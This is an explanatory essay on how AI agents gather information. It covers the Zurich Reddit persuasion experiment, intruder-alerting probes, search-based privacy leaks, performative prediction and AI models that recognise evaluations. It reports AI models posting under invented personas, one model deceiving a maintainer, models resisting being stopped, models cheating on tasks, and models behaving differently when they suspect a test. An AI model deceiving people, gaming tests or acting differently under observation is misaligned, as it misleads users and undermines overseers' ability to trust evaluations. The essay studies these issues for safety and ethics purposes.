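Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply persuades them, they award it a "delta". The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment, or that AI models wrote some of the replies.

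*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the design. Software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For the generic kind, the models saw only the post. For the personalized kind, another model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. For each reply, the system generated 16 candidates, ran a knockout tournament between them, and posted the winner after a delay that made it look human. A member of the team read every comment to screen out harmful ones.

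The personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The gap between personalized and generic replies is too small to show that profiling people helped. The human figure came from ordinary forum activity rather than random assignment, which weakens the comparison with humans. The team had commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478.

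The screening did not stop the models from inventing personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots' personas included a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. According to iAfrica, the team also lied in its instructions to the models, claiming that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

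The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, told their users, and complained to the university. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The researchers defended their findings as useful for resisting AI manipulation, then decided not to publish them. The university promised a stricter process in which researchers would coordinate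 with online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The team had a scientific reason for secrecy, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. But researchers can study AI persuasion without giving up consent altogether. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants agreed to take part, received a warning about contentious content, and could stop at any time. The researchers told them only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. This design is less realistic than a secret experiment, because participants knew they were being studied.

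### Applying the rules of human research to agents

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after hearing what will happen to them. An agent can easily display a consent form, but the form has to be true, and the agent may not know whether it is. The Zurich models had been told that people had consented, so an agent that looked for consent only in its instructions would have gone ahead. An agent needs a consent record it can check, or a consent screen it cannot remove, as in AUTO-PSYCH. If telling people in advance would spoil the result, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to them at the end, though this would not help someone who had just confided in a fictional trauma counselor.

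Equipoise is real uncertainty about which option is better. Without it, a test can leave its participants worse off, as the reminder example shows. Under the coin toss, every patient had a 50% chance of getting the worse message. Patients in the even test have the same chance, so the test leaves them no worse off and helps the other 600. Now suppose results from other clinics make the agent 80% sure that A is better. Sending A to everyone causes 0.2 × 40 = 8 extra missed doses on average. The test on 400 patients causes 8 while it runs and a few more afterwards. It might still help thousands of future patients, but each patient in it would miss an average of 0.02 extra doses instead of 0.008.

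Medical ethicists usually look for uncertainty among experts rather than in one investigator. This standard is better for agents, because an agent could meet a standard based on its own uncertainty by not reading the literature.

In an independent review, someone with no stake in the study examines it before it begins. In Zurich, a member of the team screened the comments, and the university described its committee's decisions as not binding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports on a study of 113 people recruited online. They gave consent, but the study had no ethics review because the research environment offered no access to a board. Recruitment platforms make it easy to run a study without review, and an agent with a budget could do so too.

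People can also disagree about which tests need review. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that hospitals may regard a trial of a minor change to usual care as quality improvement rather than research. The reminder test could well count as quality improvement. An agent rewarded for finishing the test should not decide whether it needs review.

A stopping rule sets out in advance when an experiment will end, whether because one option is clearly harmful, the answer is clear, or enough people have taken part. An agent can check its results after every participant, which helps it catch harm early but also gives it more chances to mistake random variation for a real difference. If two messages are equally good and the agent applies the usual 5% test after each of ten equal batches, it will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by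 requiring stronger evidence at each check. The agent must also obey the rule, and Anthropic's replays suggest that models become harder to stop once they have started. A recruitment cap that the agent can't change is more dependable than relying on the agent to stop itself.

The rules also assume that someone is responsible. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2026) reproduces an approval letter in which a US university's ethics board makes the principal investigator responsible for following the protocol. The investigator must file a new form if the data collection, the instruments or the key personnel change. An agent that redesigns its questions every hour changes the instruments each time, so a board has to approve a range of designs in advance, and someone has to make sure the agent stays within it. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a change of personnel.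 A university can't usefully warn a language model as Zurich warned its investigator, so the investigator has to be the person who authorized the agent to recruit people. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, which made him the subject of a probe that no investigator had planned.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

These rules can also be too restrictive, because an untested policy exposes people to risk too. If the clinic chooses message B by tossing a coin, all 1,000 patients get the worse message and miss 40 extra doses, and nobody finds out. Singal asks why it would be acceptable to impose a policy on everyone but not on half of them. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that health systems and other organizations often have a duty to test what they do.

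*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, and of giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomized experiment to find out which was better.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that this pattern can arise even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30% can't eat one with peanuts. Then 30% object to each dessert, but 60% object to an experiment that hands out both. In seven of the nine scenarios, different people had rated each policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how a single person would have rated the worse of the two. The experiments then scored 3.48 on average and the worse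 policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios had faulty designs. In one, a doctor may be breaking the law by testing drugs on patients, but not by simply prescribing one of them.

Meyer's group answered with five studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment comparing them (abstract reproduced in *Is randomization repugnant?*, 2020). Some participants still approved of both policies but objected to the experiment. Mazar and colleagues later concluded that the effect is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, respond that the direct replication by Mazar and colleagues reproduced the effect, and that the replications that failed had changed the scenarios. The aversion is probably real in some settings, but its strength depends heavily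 on how researchers describe the experiment.

Dietvorst and colleagues also observe that the best-known scandals over online experiments involved treatments that would have been objectionable even outside an experiment, such as lying to customers of a dating site about how well they matched someone. The Zurich study is similar, since few people would accept a forum where every trauma counselor was a bot. In the reminder test, however, either message would be acceptable on its own. For cases like this, Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking whether they would help find out.

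## Probes that other parties notice

The Zurich researchers had reason to worry about being noticed, and so does an agent that gathers information near an intruder, a rival or a trading partner. A probe can show these parties that the agent is looking, what it wants to find out, or what it already knows. The harm from their response may outweigh the value of the information.

### Alerting an intruder

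Suppose an AI agent that guards a company's network suspects that someone has broken into one of the servers. Finding out what the intruder has reached would be worth 10 to the company. The agent can query the server directly, which gives it the answer 90% of the time. But the intruder may be watching that machine, and there is a 40% chance that they notice the query and do damage worth 30. The query is therefore worth

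0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −3

The agent could instead read logs it already has. These contain the answer only half the time, but reading them doesn't alert the intruder, so this probe is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent that compared the two probes only by their chance of success would pick the wrong one.

If the logs don't have the answer, the query is still worth −3, so the agent shouldn't query the server. But if the company has good offline backups, an alerted intruder might do 20 in damage instead of 30, and the query would be worth 9 − 8 = 1. The agent should then read the logs first and query the server only if they don't have the answer, for an expected value of 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

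Official guidance recommends much the same order. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from five countries, tells responders to collect logs and other evidence first, then fix the problem without tipping off the intruder. One common mistake it lists is contacting the intruder's servers, since even a ping or a browser visit can reveal that someone has noticed the break-in. Another is resetting passwords too early, because the intruder probably has several. An alerted intruder may hide their tracks or set off ransomware, which locks up the victim's files. The advisory also warns responders not to discuss the incident over the affected network. An agent could make this mistake just by posting its suspicions in the company chat.

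The advisory is six years old, and CISA (2020), the US agency that took part in it, has archived its announcement of it. But newer guidance also relies on logs. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) calls them particularly important for preserving the information that responders need. The 2020 advisory recommends keeping logs for at least a year.

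But reading logs takes time, and an intruder who is already copying files does more damage every hour. If the damage done during the delay came to 8, reading the logs would have a net value of 5 − 8 = −3, the same as the query, and the company would do better to act on what it already knew.

### Being mistaken for an attacker

A probe can also provoke someone who was not hostile before. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that this happens between states. The book extends the security dilemma, an older idea in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm themselves in turn. An ISSF roundtable on the book traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s.

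A review in Lawfare summarizes the argument that a state must break into a network in advance if it wants to be able to attack it later. But a state that only wants the best possible defense also has reason to break in, to see what its rivals' hackers are doing. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan gives the example of the United States, which hacked Chinese hackers in the 2000s to learn how they worked and used what it learned to guide its own defenses. China could have mistaken the intrusion for something much worse.

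A state that discovers an intruder in its network can't easily tell what the intruder intends. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the state may decide that an attack is coming and escalate or strike first, or it may decide that the intruder is only preparing for a contingency. Its judgment will probably depend on how much it trusts the other state, how important the network is, and how much it fears intrusions in general.

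A made-up example shows how much depends on what the state believes about peaceful rivals. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is planning an attack, and that a rival planning one would break in 90% of the time. If it thinks a peaceful rival would break in only 5% of the time, discovering an intrusion raises the chance of an attack to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

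If the state thinks peaceful rivals break in 60% of the time, the chance rises only to about 14%. Finding an intrusion should therefore cause less alarm when defensive hacking is known to be common. But Buchanan thinks a state that finds an intrusion is unlikely to see it as defensive. Even 14% could justify a drastic response if the network runs a power grid.

One critic, Rovner, sharply distinguishes offense from defense. In a reply published by War on the Rocks, Buchanan agrees that antivirus software is purely defensive but says the distinction is hard to maintain when you look closely at what states' hackers do. Rovner also observes that most people kept shopping and sharing photos online despite attacks like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Buchanan answers that the public's behavior is little evidence of what governments fear.

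Another objection is that good defense may not require much intrusion. An article from the Belfer Center argues that cyber defense has mostly failed because of poor management. Defenders have complete access to their own systems, so they can scan them for weaknesses and keep the software up to date. If this is right, a state could become much safer without entering anyone else's network.

This objection is even more relevant to AI agents. An agent investigating an attack might want to scan the network that the attack seems to come from, but the network's owner would see only an uninvited scan. The owner may also be another victim, whose machines the attacker is using. Agents can misread probes too, as Mythos 5 did with the security firms' scanners. An agent can often learn enough from its own company's systems, and it can ask the other network's owner about the rest.

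### Questions that give secrets away

Research agents often combine a user's private documents with searches of the public web. The searches go to an outside company, which may be able to work out what is in the documents.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent working for a supermarket called Lee's Market. The agent searches the web twice for the store's growth in traffic in 2020. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and uses that number in its next search, which is about something else. Each search looks harmless, but someone who sees all three can guess that traffic grew by 15%. This is known as the mosaic effect, and it can build up quickly. If any of 1,000 companies could have sent a search, but it fits only one in ten of them, 100 candidates remain. Three unrelated searches of this kind leave about one.

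Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 tasks, most of which require an agent to go back and forth between private company documents and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to work out facts from the documents. A run counted as a leak if the second model got at least one fact fully or partly right. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways:

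| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for performance alone, with no penalty for revealing information, made the leaks worse, partly because the model searched more. The untrained model still leaked information in 25.5% of runs when instructed to be careful. The privacy-trained model also searched more than the untrained one, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% for the untrained model. It lost very little accuracy.

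These figures are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and the observer saw every search in order. But a more capable observer finds more leaks. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the observer on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 52.0% of runs before training, 75.7% after training for performance and 14.3% after privacy training.

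An observer who can't read an agent's searches can still learn a lot about them. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) considers an internet provider that sees only which sites an agent visits and when. The agents in the study visited 70–140 sites per question, which makes a distinctive pattern. The researchers showed a language model examples of these patterns along with the questions that produced them, then had it guess the questions from new patterns.

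The guesses had an average similarity score of over 73% for a question's purpose and general field, but only about 52% for its exact subject. The main comparisons used just 20 test questions. In a separate test with simulated users, a week of browsing revealed up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as age or political views. Defenses such as visiting a narrower range of sites made the attacks 29% less effective on average, with almost no loss of quality. Jeong and colleagues found that dozens of the sites an agent visited added nothing to its final report, though the visits still gave information away.

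A website can also probe the agent. *AgentTell* (2026) describes an agent that learns a private fact during a task, such as which bank its user has, and then visits a page whose owner watches the agent's actions. If the agent's choices on the page depend on the fact, the owner can infer it even if the agent never states it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies a similar attack and finds that the most practical version is to observe which of several options the agent picks. To protect a secret, an agent therefore has to behave as it would if the secret were different, as well as avoid mentioning it.

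### When it hurts to be known to know

In all these cases, someone uses what the probe reveals against the agent or its user. Game theory shows that an agent can lose even when the other party only wants to protect itself.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* presents a game by the economist Martin Osborne, which can be told as a story about a supplier and a buyer who choose at the same time. The supplier can invest in a joint project or play safe. The buyer can share the gains or gamble on one of two markets. Only one market will boom, and each is equally likely to do so. The table lists the supplier's payoff first and the buyer's second.

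| | Buyer shares | Buyer gambles on the right market | Buyer gambles on the wrong market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invests | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier plays safe | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

Suppose neither side knows which market will boom. If the supplier invests, gambling brings the buyer 1.5 on average and sharing brings 2. If the supplier plays safe, gambling brings 0.15 and sharing 0.2. The buyer therefore shares in either case. The supplier can work this out, so it invests, and both get 2.

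Suppose the buyer finds out which market will boom, and the supplier knows this. Gambling is now better for the buyer than sharing whatever the supplier does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the supplier invests, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if the supplier plays safe. The supplier expects the buyer to gamble, which would leave it with nothing if it invested, so it plays safe and gets 1. The buyer gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than it would have got without the information, even though the information was free and accurate.

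Wheeler quotes Osborne's explanation that a person deciding alone can always ignore information, whereas in a game the other players may react to it. The buyer could promise to ignore what it learned, but once the supplier had invested, the buyer would get 3 by breaking the promise instead of 2 by keeping it. Telling the supplier which market will boom doesn't help either, since the buyer would still gamble. They could solve the problem by signing a binding contract to share before the buyer looks.

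Sharing the information does help in some markets. Wheeler cites George Akerlof's example of used cars. Customers know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones, so they may refuse to buy at all. Dealers can win customers back by certifying the cars and offering warranties.

Information can also do harm when everyone receives it at once. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argues that a community of cautious people would pay someone not to reveal the future before they had traded. An example involving insurance shows why. One farmer's land yields 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and none in a dry year, while another farmer's land does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer values x sacks at √x, so each extra sack adds less value than the one before.

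If the farmers agree to pool their harvests, each gets 50 sacks whatever the weather, which is worth √50 ≈ 7.1. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is about to have a good year has no reason to share. Before that forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks would be worth the same, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to delay the forecast until they have a binding deal, when it does no harm.

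Hirshleifer notes that the conclusion is weaker when information also improves production, for instance by helping the farmers choose what to plant. *The Two Faces of Information* combines the two effects in a single model and shows when free, precise public information does more harm than good.

A person who privately learns the future can still profit. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, a trader who secretly knows the outcome sells claims that are about to become worthless and ends up with 333 units of corn instead of 200. The community has no more corn than before, so the gain comes entirely from other traders. An AI agent that calculated the value of information for its user alone would count the whole gain as a benefit.

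### When someone has predicted the look

The supplier responded to what it knew about the buyer. Decision theorists also study cases in which someone predicts whether an agent will look and sets the payoffs in advance.

In an example called Rain, from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you choose between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, you may look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes:

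| Prediction | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| You will look | $1 | $0 |
| You will not look | $0 | $2 |

You think each prediction is equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If you do look, you will become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which by your current beliefs is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. It is therefore better not to look, even though looking is free and the weather has nothing to do with the money, because looking changes what you believe about the prediction.

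This calculation uses causal decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would cause. Looking can't change what is in the boxes, so the chances stay at 50% each. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on what you should expect if you learned that you had done it. Not looking is also better by this standard, because people who don't look can expect about $2 and people who do can expect about $1.

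The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take the opaque box or both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find the million.

In Newcomb Revelation, you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. If you look, you will take both boxes, because doing so gets you $1,000 more whatever you see. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you take only the opaque box without looking, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you look, you can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist will therefore refuse to look, even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time.

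Skyrms accepts that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but tries to save the theorem by using causal decision theory. He defines the possible states of the world by the things that affect the outcome but that the agent's act can't influence, such as the money already in the box. This deals with Newcomb Revelation, because a causal decision theorist takes both boxes anyway and loses nothing by looking. But Schwarz considers the argument too loose, and Rain is a problem for it because looking costs money there even under causal decision theory. The theorem's proof assumes that you learn only the answer to your question, but in Rain you also learn that you looked, and that changes your choice.

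Ahmed and Salow suggest a more limited rule, that looking first is rational only when it lets you make your act depend on the answer. In Rain, you gain nothing by making your act depend on the weather, so under this rule you have no reason to look.

People are hard to predict reliably, but anyone with a copy of an AI agent can run it many times in the same situation and count how often it gathers information. Anthropic did something similar with its replays after its incidents. A seller with a copy of a buyer's agent could run the same kind of test before making an offer.

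## Probes that change the thing being measured

A seller who tests a copy of a buyer's agent assumes that the copy acts as it would in a real sale. If the copy recognizes the test and behaves differently, the seller learns only how the agent behaves in tests. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because its proof assumes that the result of an observation is settled before the observation is made. A real probe can change what it measures, so its answer may be false, or true only because the agent asked.

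A probe can directly change the quantity it measures, as when a trial purchase moves a price. The people or programs under study can also change their behavior because someone is measuring them. If the agent publishes a forecast, people may respond in ways that bring about or prevent the outcome.

Direct effects are the easiest to correct. Suppose an agent has to buy 200 units of a rarely traded good, and each unit it buys raises the price by one cent. The price starts at $10.00, and the agent buys 20 units to test the market. The price is now $10.20, which is higher than the original price but lower than the average of about $11.10 the agent will pay for each of the other 180 units. If the agent noted the price before its trial purchase, it can calculate how much each unit raises the price and correct for both differences.

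### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and work out what happens when a forecaster keeps learning from outcomes its own forecasts have influenced.

Suppose a library's AI agent forecasts the attendance at a weekly talk and posts the forecast online. Ten people come regardless, and one more comes for every two people in the forecast because the talk looks popular. Attendance is 10 + f/2, where f is the forecast. If the agent forecasts 10, 15 people come. If it then uses each week's attendance as the next week's forecast, the next two talks draw 17.5 and 18.75 people on average. The forecast approaches 20, the value at which it is correct.

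Only 10 people want to attend the talk, and another 10 come because of the forecast. The agent could easily conclude that all 20 want to attend, and more data of the same kind won't correct this, since its forecast error is now zero.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between a stable forecast and an optimal one. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when people respond to forecast θ, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for how far θ is from outcome Z.

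Stable: θ_S minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ_S)

Optimal: θ_O minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ)

To check that a forecast is stable, the agent holds the outcomes fixed and looks for another forecast that would have fitted them better. To find the optimal forecast, it also has to consider how each alternative would have changed the outcomes. At the library, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal under squared-error loss, because its error is zero.

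The stable and optimal forecasts can also differ, as in this version of an example from the same paper. A coin's chance of heads is 60%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 63.3%, which equals the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is 70%, although it produces only a 65% chance of heads. It is wrong by five percentage points, but it makes the coin predictable enough to lower the average squared error from about 0.232 to 0.230. An agent rewarded only for accuracy therefore has a reason to influence events so that outcomes are easier to predict.

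### When retraining settles

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β

ε is how far the outcomes shift per unit change in the forecast, γ is how strongly the loss curves upward, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. The library's ε is 0.5, which is why the gap halved every week.

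Above the limit, retraining can make forecasts worse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested. Suppose the trip takes 50 − 1.5f minutes when the app forecasts f minutes. A forecast of 20 would be stable. But if the app starts at 18, the trip takes 23 minutes, so the app next forecasts 23 and the trip takes 15.5. The next two trips take 26.75 and about 9.9 minutes, and the swings keep growing.

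This is less of a problem if many drivers ignore the app. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data does not respond to the forecast, the multiplier falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half the drivers ignore the app, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the swings die out.

Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. In an extreme version, a student with a forecast below 50% gets help and always graduates, while a student at 50% or above gets no help and always drops out. If the agent forecasts 100%, the student drops out. It then forecasts 0% for the next similar student, who graduates, and it keeps alternating. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps like this are common in practice, because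 decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

Accuracy is the wrong goal in this example. The forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 50%, at which the student gets no help and drops out. A forecast of 49% would have a slightly larger squared error (0.26 instead of 0.25), but the student would get help and graduate.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even slightly above Perdomo and colleagues' limit, finding an approximately stable forecast can be as hard as finding equilibria in games, which has no known fast general method. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way around this. The agent uses a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight. A random choice among all the forecasts it has made is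 then approximately stable, however people respond. In the school example, an agent that always forecast the average of past outcomes would end up hovering around 50%, with about half the students graduating.

A forecaster also has to learn from limited samples, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops statistical inference methods for a model being retrained in this way. But none of these results ensures that a stable forecast is a good one, and the agent at the library would still be wrong about how many people wanted to come.

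### Asking people about their behavior

Asking people a question can change their behavior even if nobody publishes a forecast. For example, people who are asked whether they plan to exercise may start to exercise more, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. In one experiment described in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, students who were asked about their intentions reported 12% more exercise two months later.

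The average effect is much less certain than that example suggests. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviors and among students. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomized trials with health-related outcomes and found an effect of 0.06 across 43 trials and about 104,000 people. If half of a group would do something without being asked, an effect of 0.24 raises that share to about 60%, and 0.06 raises it to between 52% and 53%.

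Even 0.06 may be too high. Miles and colleagues found signs that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. In the six preregistered trials, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. The estimates for flossing (0.50) and physical activity (0.21) were higher, but the flossing figure comes from two trials with fewer than 160 people in total.

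An agent asking ordinary questions can therefore usually ignore this effect, though it should be more careful when the behavior is easy and people feel they ought to do it. The agent is unlikely to notice the effect in its own data, because it would need about 4,400 people who had been asked and 4,400 who had not to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. If the agent is comparing two reminder messages and surveys both groups in the same way, the effect may largely cancel out, but Miles and colleagues warn that the questions may strengthen or weaken one of the treatments.

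### False beliefs in onlookers

A probe can also change what people believe. An agent that searches someone's inbox may mark unread messages as read, and the owner may later assume they have already dealt with those messages. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title phrase for changes to anyone's knowledge or beliefs that are not part of an agent's stated goal. Its examples include eating a cake that somebody else still expects to find in the fridge, and changing a password without telling its owner.

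Even a true belief can cause harm. Suppose that during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes both that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. An assistant that corrects only the first belief may send him into a crowd. In her talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that side effects on people's beliefs may be more dangerous than physical ones, because we can't see a false belief the way we can see a broken vase.

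To avoid these effects, Klassen and colleagues change the agent's reward. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra amount proportional to

E[V(h, s)]

where s is the state in which it leaves the world and h is what the human has observed. V is how well the human can expect to do from there. The human's choices depend on h, but their consequences depend on s, so V falls when the human is likely to act on a false belief. The agent averages over the different things the human might want.

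Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal before a human comes in. The human can't see the robot at work or look inside closed cupboards. The table shows how many points the human lost because of the robot's behavior.

| Situation | Robot considers what the human has seen | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
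| Human wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Human wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | Never finishes | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expired food in a cupboard | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot that considered the human's observations put everything back where it had been and lost 4 points for the extra steps. It also walked around the warning sign, which the other robots knocked over.

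In the last test, the robot closed a cupboard so that the human would not see the expired food and eat it. Keeping the human ignorant was harmless here, but an agent that was wrong about what was good for its user could hide useful information for the same reason. The method penalizes only the points the human loses, not false beliefs directly. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the human's possible strategies by hand, which would be much harder for a real office.

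### AI models that recognize a test

When an agent tests another AI model, the model may notice that it is in a test, for instance because tool responses contradict each other or an obstacle looks too convenient. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors. The study did not include the latest models, which may be better still. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

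This ability is hard to measure. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to work well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Counting how often models mention being tested is also unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign that the model had made this distinction.

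Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. A November 2026 study by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. They did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in the real work.

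The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist prompt injection (planted text that an agent reads and obeys as an instruction). In the latter case, they presumably took the warning for planted text. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, so the size of the gap between their results is uncertain.

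Some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task.

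Anthropic's own figures also suggest that recognizing a test often affects what a model does. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for not reporting whether those choices were better or worse. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

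An agent that tests models can't apply a standard correction, because the same suspicion lowered the scores of OpenAI's models and raised Fable 5.2's. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no difference.

### Getting a usable answer

The simplest remedy is to use records that already exist. The agent buying goods could look up past trades, and the library's agent could check attendance from before it began posting forecasts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* recommends observing models in real use alongside testing them. But using records of people's behavior raises questions of consent, and models can sometimes tell that a replayed conversation is a test. Infobae reports that they can notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

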